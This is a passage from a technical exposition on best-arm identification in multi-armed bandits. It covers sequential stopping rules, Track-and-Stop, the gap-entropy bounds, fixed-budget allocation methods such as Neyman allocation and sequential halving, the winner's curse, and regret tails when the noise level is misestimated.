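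The fix is to use a *time-uniform* limit, which noise has only a small probability of ever crossing. The simplest way to build one is to divide the permitted error probability δ among the checks, giving the check after n pairs of samples a share of δ/(n(n + 1)). These shares add up to δ over an endless run, so the total error probability is at most δ. The limit is wider than necessary, though, because the averages at neighbouring checks are almost the same and their errors usually occur together.

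Kaufmann and colleagues obtained a tighter limit for two Gaussian arms sampled equally often. After t samples in total, the learner stops if the averages differ by more than σ√(8β/t), where

β = ln(1/δ) + 3 ln ln(1/δ) + 1.5 ln ln(et/2).

Kaufmann and colleagues proved that this rule is δ-correct for δ up to 0.1. In the example with Δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the averages typically differ by enough to stop after about 7,700 samples, when β is about 9.6. The difference is then about 4.4 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for the fixed-size test. An older rule by Robbins takes about 9,100 samples, and dividing the allowed error among the looks takes about 17,000.

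The double logarithm in β is necessary. By the *law of the iterated logarithm*, a sum of k independent standard normal variables keeps returning to nearly √(2k ln ln k), so noise will eventually cross any limit that grows more slowly. Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, strengthened a 1964 result by R. H. Farrell on how many samples this requires. For any δ-correct learner, almost every scale contains gaps Δ where the learner needs at least a constant times ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² samples. The factor ln ln(1/Δ) grows very slowly, from 0.8 at a gap of 0.1 to 1.9 at a gap of 0.001. A learner can avoid it at particular gaps, but not at every gap.

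The likelihood ratio also gives a time-uniform limit. Suppose the buttons are equally good, and the shop tracks how much more likely its data would be if the top one were better by 0.002. This ratio has an expected value of 1 after any number of visitors, whichever buttons the shop chooses to show. The probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is therefore at most α, so the shop can check it after every visitor. An average of such ratios over many possible gaps has the same property, and the shop can use it without knowing the gap.

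Balsubramani tested this *mixture* method on a retailer's e-mail experiment. Among customers who received an e-mail, 1.25% made a purchase and 18.28% visited the site, compared with 0.57% and 10.62% of those who didn't. For these two outcomes, the method used 18% to 62% more pairs of customers than the theoretical minimum. Part of the excess arose because the method guards against mistakes in both directions, although the e-mail could only be better or worse, not both.

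### More than two arms

With several arms, each worse arm needs its own evidence. The bound of Kaufmann and colleagues for K arms requires at least (2σ²/Δᵢ²)·ln(1/(2.4δ)) samples from worse arm i, and as many from the best arm as from its closest rival. The difficulty of a problem therefore depends mainly on

H = 1/Δ₂² + 1/Δ₃² + … + 1/Δ_K²,

where the best arm is arm 1. Suppose there are five arms, and the four worse ones have gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Then H = 100 + 25 + 4 + 4 = 133, and three-quarters of it comes from the closest arm. Adding another arm with a gap of 0.5 would hardly change the difficulty, while adding one with a gap of 0.1 would raise H by 75%.

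Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, found the exact cost by choosing how to divide the samples. Let w₁, …, w_K be the shares of samples that go to each arm. The alternative that is hardest to exclude for rival i moves that rival and the best arm to their weighted average, and each sample provides on average

(w₁wᵢ/(w₁ + wᵢ))·Δᵢ²/(2σ²)

of evidence against it. The learner must exclude every rival, so the weakest evidence counts, and the best division makes it as strong as possible. The inverse of that maximum is the problem's *characteristic time*, T*. Every δ-correct learner needs at least T*·kl(1 − δ, δ) samples on average. For two arms, T* is 8σ²/Δ², which gives the earlier bound.

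For Gaussian arms, Balsubramani reduced the calculation to a search over a single number γ:

T* = min over γ of [1/γ + the sum over worse arms of 1/(dᵢ − γ)], with dᵢ = Δᵢ²/(2σ²),

where γ lies between 0 and the smallest dᵢ. In the five-arm example with σ = 1, T* is about 873, so a δ-correct learner needs at least 2,300 samples at δ = 0.05. The best division gives about 46% of them to the best arm, 46% to its closest rival, 6.5% to the next and just under 1% to each of the others. A learner that sampled all five arms equally would need at least 5,300. Low regret calls for a very different division, with almost all samples going to the best arm.

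The best shares depend on the means, which the learner doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's *Track-and-Stop* algorithm estimates them as it goes. After each sample, it works out the best shares for the current averages and samples the arm furthest below its target. Relying on estimates can lead to the same trap as the greedy rule, so Track-and-Stop gives priority to any arm with fewer than √t − K/2 samples after t rounds. Garivier and Kaufmann found these forced samples rarely useful in practice, but without them a run could go on forever if the second- and third-best arms were tied.

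The algorithm stops once the evidence that the leading arm is better than each other arm exceeds a threshold. For rewards of 0 or 1, a threshold of ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) makes the algorithm δ-correct. As δ approaches 0, the expected number of samples divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, the lowest value any δ-correct algorithm can achieve in this limit.

At the error rates people normally use, the algorithm takes many more samples than that. Balsubramani used it to find the most accurate of 34 image classifiers, and the most accurate of 11 language models on a general-knowledge test. Each sample scored one model on one random question. With Garivier and Kaufmann's limit, Track-and-Stop took 9 to 15 times as many samples as the lower bound at δ = 0.1. The lower bound at that δ corresponds to evidence of only 1.8, and the limit, which must hold for every problem and every stopping time, was much higher.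 A common looser limit removed most of the excess, and the error rate stayed below δ in these tests, but nobody has proved that it always does.

Forced exploration took 20% to 35% of all samples on a short problem, a trial of 22 oat varieties where T* was 48 plots. Someone planning an experiment should treat T*·kl(1 − δ, δ) as a minimum and simulate the actual stopping rule to set the budget.

### The cost of not knowing the gaps

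The characteristic time describes the cost when δ is very small. At moderate δ, a learner facing many arms also has to discover which of them are close rivals and which it can discard early. Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, proposed a formula for this cost. Group the worse arms by gap, so that gaps within a group differ by no more than a factor of 2, and let p_r be the fraction of H that comes from group r. The *gap entropy* is the sum of p_r ln(1/p_r) over the groups. It is zero if all the gaps are similar, and ln(d) if d groups contribute equally to H. Chen and Li conjectured that, for σ = 1, the lowest achievable number of samples is

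H·(ln(1/δ) + gap entropy),

up to a constant factor.

Entropy appears because the learner divides its permitted error among the groups. If it discards the arms of group r with error probability δ_r, it needs about H_r ln(1/δ_r) samples, where H_r is the group's part of H. The total is lowest when each group's share of the error equals p_r, its share of H, and substituting δ_r = δp_r gives the formula. This argument doesn't show that every learner needs the extra samples from the entropy term, since a better method might not divide its error this way.

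Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, proved a lower bound on the number of samples any learner needs. The bound covers Gaussian arms with means between 0 and 1 and δ below 0.1, and it averages over all orderings of the arms so that a learner can't benefit from guessing the best arm's label. For each group of arms, they divide the average number of samples per arm by 4^r, roughly the number needed to resolve a gap of 2^(−r). Calling the result α_r, they show that the sum of e^(−8α_r) over all groups is at most 1. A learner can therefore have a small α_r in a few groups but not in many at once. If ten groups had the same α_r, it would have to be at least ln(10)/8.

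A learner that stops after about 4^r samples of an arm can't also have stopped after a very different number, so the outcomes for widely separated groups are mutually exclusive. The proof compares all of them under one reference problem, where their probabilities add up to at most 1.

Aronow and colleagues also constructed a single algorithm that, without knowing any gaps, attains the formula up to an extra term of order ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² for the closest rival. This term already arises with two arms when the gap is unknown. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (Yao, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) independently proved the same conjectures in the same month and includes a computer-checked version of the main theorems in the proof language Lean.

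The entropy is usually small. In the five-arm example, it is about 0.7, while ln(1/δ) is 3.0 at δ = 0.05. Yao and colleagues describe a family of problems where every group contributes equally because the number of arms in a group quadruples each time the gap doubles. With ten groups, such a problem has about 350,000 arms, but its entropy is only 2.3. Someone comparing a few options can ignore this term, since the closest gap and the stopping rule matter more.

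### Settling for an arm that is nearly the best

A δ-correct learner can use almost all its samples separating two arms that are practically the same, and if their means are exactly equal it may never stop. Finding an *ε-best* arm, one whose mean is within ε of the highest, is often enough. A learner that does this with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem is *(ε, δ)-PAC*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

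For rewards of 0 or 1, Kaufmann and colleagues proved a lower bound that shows why fewer samples are needed when any arm within ε of the best is acceptable. An arm within ε of the best needs about as many samples as one with a gap of ε, however small its actual gap. An arm with a larger gap Δ needs about as many as one with a gap of Δ + ε. The number of samples therefore doesn't grow without limit as the gaps of the closest arms shrink.

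With two arms, the ordinary fixed-size test provides this guarantee. If a designer chooses 541 samples per arm for a gap of 0.1 and the true gap is at least that large, the chance of picking the wrong arm is at most 5%. If the true gap is smaller, either arm is within 0.1 of the best. The designer therefore needs to know only the smallest gap that matters, not the true gap.

The same test extends to K arms if the permitted error for each rival is δ/(K − 1). For five arms, σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 1,000 samples per arm, or 5,000 in total. Splitting the error adds a factor that grows with ln(K). *Median elimination* avoids that factor by sampling the arms equally in each round and then discarding the half with the lower sample means. It needs on the order of K ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, and Chen and Li note that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case.

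A larger ε requires fewer samples but risks losing more reward. If the shop sets ε to 0.004, accepting any button within 0.004 of the best sales rate, it needs about 16,000 visitors per button, a quarter of the 65,000 needed for a difference of 0.002. But the real difference is 0.002, so the shop would pick the worse button about 21% of the time, and that mistake would lose 2,000 sales per million visitors.

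## Dividing a fixed budget among the arms

Sometimes the number of samples is set before the experiment starts, perhaps because a trial has money for 1,000 patients or a shop has two weeks for its test. With a fixed budget, the learner can only decide how to divide the samples among the arms.

### Two arms with different noise

The formulas so far mostly assumed that both arms have the same noise level. Suppose instead that arm 1 has noise level σ₁ and receives n₁ samples, and arm 2 has σ₂ and receives the remaining n₂ of the n samples. The difference between their averages has variance

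σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂.

The variance of the estimated gap is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. Moving one sample from arm 2 to arm 1 reduces the first term by about σ₁²/n₁² and increases the second by about σ₂²/n₂². The variance is lowest when these changes are equal, so each arm should receive samples in proportion to its standard deviation (n₁/n₂ = σ₁/σ₂). Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It gives a variance of (σ₁ + σ₂)²/n, compared with 2(σ₁² + σ₂²)/n for an equal split.

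If two arms have reward standard deviations σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 3, the noisier arm should get three-quarters of the samples. The estimated difference in means then has variance 16/n, compared with 20/n for an equal split. With 1,000 samples and a gap of 0.2, the chance of picking the wrong arm is 5.7%, compared with 7.9% for an equal split, which would need 1,250 samples to do as well.

| Noisier arm's σ divided by the other's | Best share for the noisier arm | Extra samples needed with an equal split |
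|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 4% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 67% |

Neyman allocation can reduce the variance by at most half compared with an equal split, and it does so only when one arm has no noise. For Gaussian arms, Kaufmann and colleagues also proved that adapting the shares to the rewards cannot make the error probability fall faster on long runs than Neyman allocation does. Someone who knows the noise levels can therefore fix the shares in advance.

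For yes-or-no rewards, an unequal split usually gains little, because the noise level depends only on the mean, so arms with similar means have similar noise. The shop's buttons have noise levels of 0.222 and 0.218, and splitting the visitors equally makes the variance of the estimated gap less than 0.01% higher than the best split would.

### Estimating the noise levels

If the noise levels are unknown, an experimenter can estimate them in a small pilot and put the estimates into Neyman's formula, but the estimates can be badly wrong. For example, if the shop shows each button to 15 visitors in the pilot, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one button makes no sales. That button's rewards are then all identical, so its estimated noise level is zero and the formula gives it no visitors in the main experiment.

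Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, compared ways of using a pilot in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30 people, using the estimates directly to divide the sample gave an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine cases, because some runs left an arm with no samples. An equal split lost at most 0.84% in the two-arm designs.

Yamin proposes calculating a confidence interval for each noise level and using the midpoints in Neyman's formula. After a small pilot the intervals are wide and their midpoints similar, so the split stays close to equal, then moves towards the Neyman shares as the evidence improves. For a total budget of n, Yamin recommends a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) samples, or 100 out of 1,000. Experimenters rarely use pilots this way. Of 10,905 trials in the American Economic Association's registry, 991 reported a pilot, but only 24 reported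 using it to set the shares.

A learner can also update its estimates throughout the run. Kato (2024), in *Locally Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Two-Armed Gaussian Bandits*, studied a rule that samples each arm with a probability proportional to its current estimated noise level. At the end, the rule estimates each mean with a formula that corrects for the changing probabilities by dividing each reward's deviation from the arm's running average by the probability of choosing that arm. Kato proved that as the gap approaches zero, the error probability falls at the same rate as if the noise levels were known. The proof assumes known bounds on the means and variances, though these can be very loose.

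Having to estimate the noise levels does little harm when the gap is small, for two reasons. First, small errors in the shares hardly matter. With noise levels of 1 and 3, giving the quieter arm 30% of the samples instead of 25% increases the variance by only 1.2%. Second, although large errors matter more, the probability of badly misjudging a noise level falls as the budget grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the gap. The probability of ranking the arms wrongly falls more slowly when the gap is smaller, so at small enough gaps nearly all mistakes come from noise in the average rewards.

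This argument doesn't cover large gaps, where a few samples are enough to identify the best arm but too few to estimate the noise well. *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (2025) accounts explicitly for the unknown variances and finds a different, more complicated optimal allocation, which can change abruptly.

### Reducing the noise by pairing

Dividing the samples well can at best halve the variance, but pairing them can reduce it much further. If the learner can observe both arms under the same conditions, such as two language models answering the same question, it can average the differences within pairs. The variance of one difference is

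σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. If some questions are hard for both models, ρ is positive, and taking the difference cancels much of the variation caused by the questions.

Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and another answers 78%. Only the better model is right on 6% of questions, and only the other is right on 4%. Reducing the chance of picking the worse model to 5% takes about 2,240 questions per model if they answer separate questions, but about 670 if they answer the same ones.

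Pairing requires equal numbers of samples from each arm, so it rules out Neyman allocation when the noise levels differ. If the noise standard deviations are 1 and 3 and the correlation within pairs is ρ, the gap estimated from n samples in n/2 pairs has variance (20 − 12ρ)/n. This is lower than Neyman's 16/n if ρ exceeds 1/3. A negative correlation makes pairing worse than sampling the arms separately.

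In simulations, the experimenter can create the correlation. To compare two ways of staffing a call centre, for example, a simulator can generate one sequence of calls and run both arrangements on it. This technique, called *common random numbers*, works as long as a busy day is hard for both arrangements. The shop cannot use pairing because each visitor sees only one button.

With paired comparisons, we still have to decide how many pairs to take from each kind of question. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) uses Neyman's rule. The best number of pairs of each kind is proportional to qσ/√c, where q is the weight of that kind in the final score, σ is the standard deviation of its paired differences and c is the cost of one pair. If two kinds differ only in cost and one costs four times as much per pair, it gets half as many pairs.

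### Sequential halving

With many arms, an equal split wastes samples on arms that are clearly bad. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced *sequential halving*, which needs no information about the gaps. With K arms, it divides the budget equally among about log₂ K rounds. Like median elimination, it samples the remaining arms equally in each round and then drops the worse half.

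With eight arms and 2,400 samples, sequential halving has three rounds of 800. Each arm gets 100 samples in the first round, the best four get 200 each in the second, and the last two get 400 each in the third. The two finalists therefore receive 700 samples each, compared with 300 under an equal split. In the usual version, each round's averages use only that round's samples. If σ = 1 and the finalists' means are 0.1 apart, the last round picks the worse one 7.9% of the time, while comparing them after 300 samples each would do so 11% of the time. Sequential halving also has a small risk of dropping the best arm in an earlier round.

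For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of ending with the wrong arm is at most

3 log₂(K)·exp(−n/(8H₂ log₂ K)),

where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² when the arms are numbered from best to worst. This bound helps in comparing problems but is far too cautious for planning. For the earlier example with five arms and gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, H₂ is 200, and the bound requires about 18,000 samples for a 5% error. A simple equal split achieves that error with about 1,250.

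### Halving with unequal noise

Some arms can be much noisier than others. Films with a devoted audience may get both very high and very low ratings, while others get similar ratings from everyone. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) adapts sequential halving to this case. Its algorithm, SHVar, assumes that each arm's reward variance σ² is known. Within each round, it samples the arm with the highest σ²/N, where N is the number of samples that arm has received in the round. By the end of the round, the samples are divided in proportion to σ², so all the arms' averages have the same standard error.

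Suppose a round divides m samples among eight arms, one with σ = 3 and seven with σ = 1. Under an equal split, the difference between the noisy arm's average and a quiet arm's average has a variance of 80/m, while the difference between two quiet arms' averages has a variance of 16/m. SHVar gives the noisy arm 9/16 of the samples, which makes the variance 32/m for every pair. Comparisons among quiet arms become less precise, but the noisy arm is much less likely to eliminate a better arm by chance.

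SHVar divides samples in proportion to σ² because it controls the error of every arm's average. Neyman allocation divides them in proportion to σ because it controls the error of a single difference. If only two arms remain, with σ = 1 and σ = 3, SHVar gives them 10% and 90% of the round's m samples. The variance of their estimated difference is then 20/m, the same as for an equal split. Neyman shares would give a lower variance in this last round.

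The second algorithm of Lalitha and colleagues, SHAdaVar, is for unknown noise levels. It replaces σ² with an upper confidence bound,

(sample variance)/(1 − 2√(ln(1/δ)/(N − 1))),

where δ is the probability that the true variance exceeds the bound. With δ = 0.05, each arm first needs 13 samples in every round for the formula to work. The bound is then over a thousand times the sample variance, but it falls to about 1.5 times after 100 samples and 1.1 times after 1,000.

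Overestimating an arm's variance is safer than using the sample variance directly. If an arm's first few rewards happen to be similar, its sample variance is too low, and a learner relying on it would sample the arm too little and be slow to discover the error. The greedy rule can fail in the same way when it underestimates an arm's mean. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses the same kind of optimistic variance estimate to divide a fixed number of queries to a language model that grades answers, and proves that the result is competitive with knowing the variances.

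Lalitha and colleagues tested their algorithms on 64 Gaussian arms, half of them with low variance, in 5,000 runs for each setting. SHVar made the fewest mistakes at every budget, and an equal split made the most. Surprisingly, ordinary sequential halving beat two older algorithms that estimate the gaps. SHAdaVar made more mistakes than VBR, an earlier variance-based method, at small budgets, but it made fewer at larger ones and came close to SHVar.

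In a second test, the arms were films and the rewards were ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with missing ratings filled in by a statistical model. The two new algorithms did best at most budgets, although the ratings weren't Gaussian. With 128 films, VBR did poorly at every budget. It drops only one arm per round, so it spreads the budget over many more rounds than halving does.

SHVar can spend much of a round on noisy arms whose means are so low that a few samples would be enough to drop them. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues avoided this in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) by adapting a fixed-confidence algorithm. The algorithm samples each arm until its average is accurate to about ε, drops the arms that are more than 2ε behind the leader, halves ε and repeats. An arm with a large gap therefore drops out early, even if it is noisy.

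A fixed-confidence algorithm may not finish within the budget, so Balagopalan and colleagues split the budget into several parts and run the algorithm separately in each, starting with an extremely small permitted error and raising it each time. They abandon any run that uses up its part and accept the answer of the first run that finishes.

In a test on 32 Gaussian arms with variances between 1 and 2, one arm trailed the best by 0.1 and the others by 0.8. The method made fewer mistakes than both ordinary halving and SHVar at every budget except the smallest, 1,000 samples. It wastes the samples from abandoned runs, which is a serious loss when the budget is small.

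### No algorithm is best on every problem

With fixed confidence, Track-and-Stop needs the fewest possible samples on every problem as the permitted error approaches zero. Researchers looked for a similar algorithm for fixed budgets. With a budget of n samples, a reasonable algorithm's error probability falls roughly like exp(−n/h), where h measures how hard the problem is for that algorithm. The natural benchmark is the best fixed allocation, which someone who knew all the means would choose before sampling.

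For two Gaussian arms with known noise levels, a single rule matches the best fixed allocation on every problem, because the Neyman shares don't depend on the means. With two arms and yes-or-no rewards, the best shares do depend on the unknown means, and Degenne (2023) proved in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that no algorithm can do this. This makes little practical difference, since Kaufmann and colleagues found that an equal split is very close to the best one.

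Degenne proved the same for Gaussian arms with equal noise, but only if there are more than about 380 billion of them. Goldberger (2026) proved it for three or more arms in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which it needs at least 1 + ln(K)/8 times as many samples as the best fixed allocation to reach the same very small error. Goldberger's more exact formula gives at least 17% more samples for three arms and 80% more for ten.

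The proof starts from a problem where arm 1 is slightly better than arm 2 and all the other arms are much worse. On many other problems, an unlucky run produces rewards that look as if they came from this one. If arm 2 is the best, only more samples of arms 1 and 2 could reveal the mistake, while if arm 3 is the best, the learner needs more samples of arm 3. The learner can't tell these cases apart during the unlucky run, so it has to divide its samples to cover all of them, whereas the best fixed allocation for each problem can concentrate on the arms that matter there.

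A learner's mistakes happen on untypical runs, where the estimated means are wrong and so are the sampling shares based on them. It therefore isn't enough for the shares to approach the ideal ones on typical runs. With fixed confidence, the learner can keep sampling until later samples outweigh the misleading early ones.

The loss is limited, however. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that their conversion from fixed confidence to fixed budget increases the number of samples by at most logarithmic factors. Goldberger's worst cases are also artificial, because the distances between the arms' means grow without limit. No ranking of the methods holds for every problem, so an experimenter can choose between them by simulating them on problems similar to the one at hand.

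### Reporting the winner

After the last sample, the arm with the highest average is the natural choice, but its average tends to exceed its true mean because an arm can rank first partly through favourable noise. If ten arms have the same true mean and each average has a standard error of 0.1, the highest average is expected to be about 0.15 above the true mean, even though each average on its own is unbiased.

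This *winner's curse* grows with the noise in the averages and shrinks as the winner's true advantage increases. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) point this out for online experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. In the shop's trial with 10,000 visitors per button, the winning button leads by 0.0030 on average, although the true difference is 0.0020. With 65,000 visitors per button, the average lead is about 0.0021.

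A biased average doesn't make the choice of arm any worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the reward lost by a wrong choice depends only on which arm is chosen, not on its estimated value. The bias matters when people use the estimate for another decision, such as whether an expensive redesign will pay for itself, or compare machine-learning models by the score of whichever version did best in testing.

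The simplest correction is to sample the winner again and report only the new average, which is unbiased because the new rewards played no part in the selection. In the example with ten arms, if σ = 1 and each arm had 100 samples, another 100 samples of the winner give a standard error of 0.1 and increase the total number of samples by 10%. Pooling them with the winner's original 100 would leave half of the bias. If the budget is fixed, the experimenter has to set these samples aside in advance, and *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) includes a validation stage in its version of sequential halving. To estimate how much better the winner is than the current option, the experimenter needs fresh samples of both.

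If no more samples are available, statistical corrections can help. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed confidence intervals that remain valid after selection and adapt to the amount of bias. Mudd and colleagues instead combine the result with a prior based on earlier experiments, which lowers the estimate when the winner's result is surprisingly large. That correction is sensitive to the prior, so it works best for organisations that have run many similar experiments.

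## Setting the amount of exploration when the noise level is uncertain

To keep regret low, a learner needs a value for the noise level from the first round, because the size of its exploration bonus depends on it. That value is usually a guess. If it is too high, the learner loses reward by continuing to pull arms it could have dropped. If it is too low, the learner can abandon the best arm for most of a run, which usually increases regret far more.

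If the learner assumes a noise level of σ and α is 1/t in round t, the UCB bonus for an arm with n samples is σ√(2 ln(t)/n). The learner keeps returning to a worse arm until this bonus has shrunk to about Δ, which takes roughly 2σ² ln(T)/Δ² samples regardless of the true noise level σ₀. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the learner samples the worse arm about 2,800 times if it assumes σ = 1, 11,000 times if it assumes 2 and 700 times if it assumes 0.5. The Lai–Robbins minimum is the same formula with σ₀ in place of σ, so a learner that assumes too little noise explores less than that minimum.

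In Thompson sampling, the assumed noise variance σ² determines how quickly beliefs narrow. If the prior for an arm's mean is Gaussian with variance τ², the belief after n samples is Gaussian with variance 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²), or about σ²/n once n is large. Halving σ then halves the width of the beliefs, so the learner tries an arm that looks worse much less often. *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (Saha and Kveton, 2023) notes that overestimating the noise variance is typically safe but slows learning, while underestimating it can make regret grow linearly with the length of the run.

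### Assuming too little noise

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, worked out how often a UCB learner with the wrong noise level fails. For two arms with Gaussian rewards, they proved that

P(the learner chooses the worse arm more than x times) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²)

on long runs, for x between slightly more than ln(T) and almost T. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides agree in the limit, so constant factors can differ. The same result holds for Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors.

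A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the best arm starts badly, and its first n rewards average D below the worse arm's mean. The learner returns to it when its bonus has grown to D, which happens at about round x, where

nD²/(2σ²) = ln(x).

The probability of such a bad start is about exp(−n(D + Δ)²/(2σ₀²)), because the average has to fall D + Δ below the best arm's own mean. Substituting n = 2σ² ln x / D² gives x^(−(σ²/σ₀²)(1 + Δ/D)²). For a very bad start, D is much larger than Δ, so the last factor is close to 1 and the exponent is approximately −σ²/σ₀², which does not depend on the gap.

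Suppose the learner assumes σ = 1 and the gap is Δ = 0.1. If the best arm's first reward is 3.7 below the worse arm's mean, the learner neglects the best arm for roughly the first 1,000 rounds. The chance of a first reward at least that low is 0.007% if the true noise level is also 1, but 2.8% if it is 2.

The expected number of wrong choices is the sum of these probabilities over all x up to T. If the exponent is −1, the sum grows like ln(T), and if it is −κ with κ below 1, the sum grows like T^(1−κ). If the true noise level is twice the assumed one, κ = 1/4, so the expected number of wrong choices grows at about T^(3/4).

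| True noise level divided by assumed | Growth of wrong choices | Effect of a run ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln(T) | adds a fixed number |
| 1.1 | T^0.17 | multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 1.5 | T^0.56 | multiplies them by 3.6 |
| 2 | T^0.75 | multiplies them by 5.6 |
| 3 | T^0.89 | multiplies them by 7.7 |

Underestimating the noise of the worse arm does not have this effect. Fan and Glynn's general formula for the second-best arm depends on the best arm's reward distribution and the learner's assumed noise level, but on the second-best arm only through its mean. They also showed that in runs with large regret, the worse arms' average rewards are close to their true means. A learner would overrate a worse arm throughout a long run only if that arm gave unusually high rewards in a fixed share of all rounds. The probability of this falls exponentially with T, whereas about ln(T) poor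 rewards are enough to make the learner underrate the best arm.

### Rare failures with the right noise level

Even when the noise level is correct, as in the first row of the table, the probability of more than x wrong choices falls only as 1/x. Fan and Glynn proved this for every algorithm that matches the Lai–Robbins bound on Gaussian rewards. The expected regret is still logarithmic, but even a slight underestimate of the noise makes it grow as a power of T.

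This does not show up in typical runs. With σ = σ₀ = 1, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the long-run formulas give a regret of about 276 with a standard deviation of about 105. These figures leave out the rare runs in which the learner abandons the best arm, which make the average squared regret grow roughly in proportion to T. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, had already warned that algorithms with logarithmic expected regret look less attractive once this risk is considered.

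Rewards of 0 or 1 are somewhat safer, because a single reward can't be arbitrarily bad. The best arm's worst start is n zeros in a row, which has probability (1 − μ₁)^n if its mean is μ₁. A UCB rule for such rewards then neglects that arm until about round (1 − μ₂)^(−n), where μ₂ is the other arm's mean. The tail exponent is therefore −ln(1 − μ₁)/ln(1 − μ₂). It is −1.43 for means of 0.9 and 0.8, but −1.04 for the shop's two buttons, which is hardly better than in the Gaussian case. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) proves upper bounds on the tail for much broader classes of rewards, including all rewards within a known range. For rewards with finitely many possible values, its bound matches the lower bound exactly.

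### Correlated rewards

A learner can know the variance of a single reward exactly and still underestimate the noise if successive rewards are correlated. For example, a shop's sales might be high for several days in a row during a holiday and then low for a week, so ten consecutive days provide less information than ten independent days would.

Fan and Glynn studied Gaussian rewards in which each reward from an arm depends on the previous one with correlation β. The average of many such rewards has a variance (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as large as if they were independent. Even if the learner knows the variance of each reward, the chance of more than x wrong choices then falls no faster than about x^(−(1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is the earlier result with the larger variance in place of σ₀². A correlation of 0.5 triples the variance of the average, so the number of wrong choices grows at least about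 as fast as T^(2/3). The failure rate in their simulations was close to this bound.

In another example, the rewards are 0 or 1 and the best arm succeeds 80% of the time, with a gap of 0.1. If the rewards are independent, the tail exponent is −1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.58. Regret then grows as about T^0.42 rather than logarithmically.

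These results assume that an arm's rewards change only when the learner chooses it. If good and bad periods pass regardless of the learner's choices, as they would in a shop, a bad period may end before the learner returns to the arm, and the formulas don't apply directly.

### The price of extra exploration

The obvious protection against underestimated noise is a larger exploration bonus. Fan and Glynn multiply the ln(t) term in the bonus by 1 + b, where the operator chooses b. For Gaussian rewards, this is the same as assuming a variance of (1 + b)σ². If the true variance is σ², the chance of more than x wrong choices falls as x^(−(1+b)), and the expected regret on long runs is 1 + b times as large as with the original bonus.

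No algorithm can get this protection with less regret. Fan and Glynn proved that if an algorithm's probability of choosing a worse arm in a fixed share of all rounds falls as T^(−(1+b)) on every problem, its expected regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins minimum.

Suppose an operator estimates a noise level of 1 but thinks it could be as high as 1.5. Keeping regret logarithmic across that range requires 1 + b = 2.25. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the long-run formula then gives a regret of about 620 instead of 276. This increase is known and limited, whereas without the adjustment a noise level of 1.5 would make regret grow as T^0.56. The same adjustment protects against correlated rewards. Fan and Glynn proved this for rewards that take finitely many values and depend only on the previous reward, and their simulations suggest that it works more widely.

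If the operator has no upper limit for the noise level, no fixed b is enough. In *Bandit algorithms: Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness*, Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2021) considered all sub-Gaussian rewards, whatever their constant. They proved that an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every such problem must have more than logarithmic regret on all of them. This is because an arm that seems worse might give an enormous reward with a tiny probability, which could make it the best arm while hardly changing the data the learner expects to see.

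Ashutosh and colleagues replace 2σ² in the bonus with a function f(t) that grows very slowly and without limit, which gives √(f(t) ln(t)/n). Regret is only slightly worse than logarithmic. The bonus eventually becomes large enough for any noise level, but this can take a long time. If f(t) = ln(t), then f(t) reaches 2σ₀² after about 3,000 rounds when the noise level σ₀ is 2, and after about 66 million rounds when σ₀ is 3. They therefore suggest starting from the best available estimate of the noise level, for example f(t) = 8σ² plus a slowly growing term.

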